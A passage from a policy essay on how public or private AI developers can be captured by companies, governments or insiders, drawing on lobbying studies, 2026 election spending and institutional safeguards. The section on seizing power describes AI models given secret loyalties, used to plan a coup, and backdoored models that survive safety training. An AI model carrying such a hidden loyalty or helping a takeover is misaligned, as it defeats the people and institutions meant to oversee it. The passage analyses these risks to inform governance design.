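Suppliers gain leverage more gradually. Engineers write software for one company's chips or cloud, and each new model adds to the work of switching to another supplier. After a few years, the supplier can raise its price or ask for early access to research. A state that owns its data centres avoids depending on a cloud supplier but still has to buy chips.

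Staff who hope for a job in industry may go easy on their future employer without any bribe or promise. Cédric O, a former French government minister, helped found Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from parts of the EU's AI Act. A public developer would have this problem throughout its research staff, who could earn far more at competing companies. Banning staff from joining those companies for several years after they leave would reduce the temptation, but would also put off the people the developer most needs.

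Whoever controls technical information can influence a decision before it reaches the board. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who know they lack expertise seek it from dominant companies, which have a stake in the advice they give. A state that built its own models would depend less on those companies, but its ministers would then depend on its own engineers, who might overstate a model's safety to protect their project or its danger to get a bigger budget.

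Potential captors include AI companies and also groups whose income AI threatens. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator, lists teachers, health care providers, lawyers and media companies among these groups. Lawyers, for example, could press a public developer to stop its model from drafting wills and would describe this as consumer protection.

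### What policy insiders report

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, asking congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and others close to AI policy which of these channels companies were using.

| Channel | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for instance by framing rules as a gift to China | 15 |
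| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding or steering academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of technology executives and experts | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Most interviewees feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Stigler originally worried about nearly the reverse, strict rules that keep out competitors, but this came up in only three interviews. Most interviewees also did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

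The counts show how many interviews a channel came up in, not how much it changes policy. Wei and colleagues recruited some interviewees through their own contacts, spoke to nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, and showed interviewees a list of channels before asking which mattered. The interviews also predate nearly all the events that make the question urgent now, including the federal shareholdings and the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos.

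In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied 100 news articles published around the negotiation of the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. They found 249 instances that matched known patterns of corporate capture, and the claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common. This is good evidence that companies try to influence the rules, but most of the instances would not meet Carpenter and Moss's second condition, because a company can make such a claim without changing a law.

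### AI money in the 2026 elections

Large AI companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, according to a count by the campaign group Issue One cited in Built In's *The 2026 Midterms Could Decide AI’s Future*. By July 2026, Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* page had traced more than $207 million in contributions from AI industry sources during the election cycle, $42 million of it listed under Donald Trump.

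The best-known spenders were super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give the money to candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that they spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats. One network, Leading the Future, has backing from OpenAI's president and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. However, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred a related non-profit from using the company's donations on elections.

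The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law. Bores lost, but to another Democrat who had campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future also spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, the most it spent on any competitive seat, and he or she lost in November.

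By one count during the primaries, in a news story republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that a super PAC can reach a high win rate by backing favourites. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Political spending can also have effects that don't show up in election results. Giving money to candidates who are sure to win still buys goodwill, and lawmakers may avoid a subject to keep a super PAC out of their next race.

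The companies clearly acted, but the elections are poor evidence that they got the Congress they wanted. The spending is more worrying when compared with the cost of a public developer, because the total of $79 million was less than 1 per cent of the annual cost of a one-gigawatt developer. A private company that feared a public rival might find it much cheaper to help elect people who would cut the rival's budget than to build a better model.

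### Capture by the government of the day

A publicly owned developer is captured when the people in office use it for their own advantage, in breach of its founding law. A new direction after an election is not in itself capture, because an elected government is entitled to change what a public body does. But those in office might, for example, have the developer adjust the model before an election so that it describes their opponents slightly less favourably. Voters would find this hard to detect, since nobody can read a political bias directly from billions of weights.

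Governments already try to influence models through what they buy. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". Supporters saw this as correcting bias in the other direction. A company that disagrees can give up the contract and leave its model unchanged, while a state developer would have to retrain its model.

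Pressure can also be informal, as in the Intel deal. Even supporters of public shareholding are uneasy about such deals. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, want the public to have a say in how AI companies change work and public debate, but they concede that public debate played little or no role in the Trump deals.

### Seizing power with fewer people

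The most extreme form of executive capture is a coup. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could make one easier even in an established democracy. Until now, anyone seizing or keeping power illegally has needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the government, and those people could refuse. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to parliament moved slowly, and lawmakers got inside and voted to end it within hours. AI systems that did the work of soldiers and officials might carry out such orders without delay.

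Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A leader could openly replace people with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside a developer could give a model a secret loyalty, which it would keep when armies and ministries adopted it. Or a few senior people could keep the strongest model to themselves and use its skill at strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking to plan a takeover. The argument concerns systems that surpass the best human experts in such fields, and armies still consist mostly of people. But legislatures would need to write the rules before such systems were in place.

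Public ownership could raise or lower this risk. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and a state developer puts all three in one chain of command. But the head of a private company far ahead of everyone else would answer to no voters. Davidson and colleagues separate concentration between AI projects from concentration within the leading one, which helps to compare the proposals. A public option adds a project and leaves private rivals whose models could help to expose or resist a plot. Nationalising every leading company would remove those rivals and much of the protection they provide. A single national project is therefore the most dangerous arrangement for this risk, unless its rules spread access very widely.

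Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse inside each project, audits for secret loyalties, access for several parties, and government purchases from more than one independent provider. The audits are the least certain to work. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave badly only when a particular cue appeared, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. It is easier to check that a government buys from several providers, and doing so would force a plotter to corrupt more than one model.

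### Open projects and their suppliers

No minister can dismiss the maintainers of an open-source model, and the model is available to everyone. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue in *Why "open" AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that this openness can still strengthen the largest companies. They accept that open models are easier to inspect, reuse and build on, but point out that a few companies control most of the chips, data centres, human raters and software tools needed to build and run them.

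Meta, for example, released its software library PyTorch for free, and researchers around the world learned to use it. Their improvements now fit easily into Meta's own products, and new recruits already know its tools. Nvidia's programming tools have a similar effect and also keep users on Nvidia's chips. Cloud companies earn money when customers run an open model, whoever made it.

Widder, Whittaker and West add that companies use openness's good reputation in lobbying. Wei and colleagues' interviews lend this some support, since one European researcher described attempts to widen the AI Act's exemption for open-source models so far that it would weaken the law.

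A company captures an open-source project only if it steers the project as well as profits from it, perhaps by employing most of the maintainers or deciding who gets computing time. The critique that openness entrenches the leading companies is also stronger for chips and tools than for models. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have used open release to take customers from the leading American companies, although many of those customers run the models on American clouds.

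### Fixed terms and dismissal for cause

The usual protection for a public body is to give its leaders fixed terms and let the government dismiss them only for misconduct or neglect. In the United States, this protection has become much weaker. In March 2025, Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission because keeping them did not fit his administration's priorities, although the law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for him by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overturning a precedent from 1935. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, so he must be able to remove anyone who exercises it for him.

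The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar agencies without cause. The bill Senator Sanders introduced eleven days before the ruling would protect members of its AI commission from such removal, but that protection is now unlikely to survive.

The ruling leaves some protection in place. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court kept Lisa Cook on the board of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, where her term runs until 2038. The Congressional Research Service reads this as upholding the governors' protection because of the bank's distinct history, while the National Constitution Center stresses the narrower point that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. The court also did not settle the status of special courts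 such as the Tax Court, lower officials appointed by agency heads, or offices that hold no executive power.

The last of these could matter for AI. The court counted making binding rules, judging cases and suing people as executive power. A regulator does all three, but a public developer that only trained models and offered them to users might do none. Congress would therefore have a better chance of protecting the developer's board if it assigned AI regulation to a different body. No court has tested this, and the government could argue that running a public service under an act of Congress is also executive work.

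The Senate can still reject nominees, and Congress can also pass a law requiring a quorum or a supermajority before a board acts. If each party held some of the seats, the president's side would then need a vote from the other. The president could dismiss the opposition's members and leave their seats empty, but then the board couldn't act. An AI developer could tolerate a board that can't approve releases, but shutdowns would need a rule that is easier to meet, as in a council of states.

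Other countries can still protect officials from removal without cause. In 2019, the EU's highest court overturned Latvia's suspension of its central bank governor because Latvia had not produced enough evidence of misconduct.

### Charters and separate income

The BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, has two protections that a public developer could copy. A royal charter fixes its purposes and structure for about a decade at a time, currently until the end of 2027. Households with a television pay for it through a licence fee, so Parliament does not vote on its budget every year. These protections have helped the BBC broadcast much that governments disliked.

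But ministers set the fee. In 2010, after negotiations that lasted only days, they froze it for six years and made the BBC pay for the World Service, which the Foreign Office had funded. In 2015, they passed the cost of free licences for people over 75 to the BBC. The government also chooses the chair. Richard Sharp resigned as chair in 2023 after an inquiry found he had not disclosed potential conflicts of interest, including a minor part in an offer to help Boris Johnson, the prime minister who chose him, with a personal loan.

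The BBC's charter protects it best in the years between funding settlements. A public AI developer would have fewer such years, because a fee that covered its compute at the start of a charter would fall far short within two or three years. A charter could fix the developer's purposes for a decade, but its income would need a formula tied to the cost of compute.

### Rules for public funds

Norway's oil fund is worth about $2 trillion and buys only foreign assets, so ministers cannot use it to reward companies at home. Under a 2001 guideline, governments should on average spend no more than the fund's expected real return, now 3 per cent a year. They exceeded this limit during the pandemic but later returned below it, even though no court enforces the guideline.

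The fund's ethical rules were less stable. In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions after the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, warned that the rules might force it to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies. A fund that owned only AI companies, as Sanders proposes, would face far more of that pressure.

Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's oil fund, and the principal has remained intact. The formula for the yearly dividend is in an ordinary law. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money to help close a budget gap. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that he could, because the legislature has to approve the dividend like any other spending. Politicians have set the amount each year since then. The American AI fund would have no constitutional protection for its principal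 or its dividend, so a later Congress could spend both.

### Rivals, publication and forks

A government can set up two public developers to check each other. The United States did this with nuclear weapons when it founded the Livermore laboratory in 1952 as a competitor to Los Alamos. The two laboratories still review each other's weapons work. This helps against technical mistakes and self-serving staff, but it would do little against a president, because both laboratories answer to the same department. Developers under different governments would be safer. Each additional one-gigawatt developer would cost $11.5 billion a year, which is a strong argument for buying some models from private companies instead.

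Publishing decisions is much cheaper. In 1993, the Federal Reserve agreed to release full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after five years. The economists Hansen, McMahon and Prat found that inexperienced members then prepared better but also agreed with the others more readily, and judged the overall effect positive. A public AI developer could publish its votes, contracts and prices immediately and hold back dangerous technical details for a few years.

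The right to fork has the best record of protecting open-source software from capture. After Oracle bought the company behind the office program OpenOffice in 2010, many contributors who distrusted its plans left to develop a copy, or fork, called LibreOffice. Most versions of Linux adopted the fork, and Oracle gave the original away the next year. A community could likewise keep using an open model after a company had taken over the project. But it would not have the chips to train a successor, so its threat to leave would weaken as the model aged. For the most capable models, the danger of malicious forks may outweigh the benefit of this protection.

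| Form of ownership | Likeliest captor | Early sign | Best protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company with a public mission | Investors, and staff who own shares | Safety promises weaken before a fundraising round | Laws that bind every developer |
| State as shareholder | Ministers who want revenue or favours | Rules loosen for companies the state partly owns | A separate regulator, with all holdings and votes public |
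| State developer | The head of government | Unexplained dismissals or changes to the model | Specific duties in law, cross-party votes on releases, independent rivals |
| Group of states | The host country or largest payer | One country supplies most of the staff and contracts | Power for a few small members to halt a model |
| Cooperative | Managers and the largest users | Low turnout and unopposed candidates | Open elections and outside audits |
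| Open-source community | Companies that supply chips, cloud services or maintainers | One company employs most of the maintainers | Computing time from several sources, and the right to fork where release is safe |
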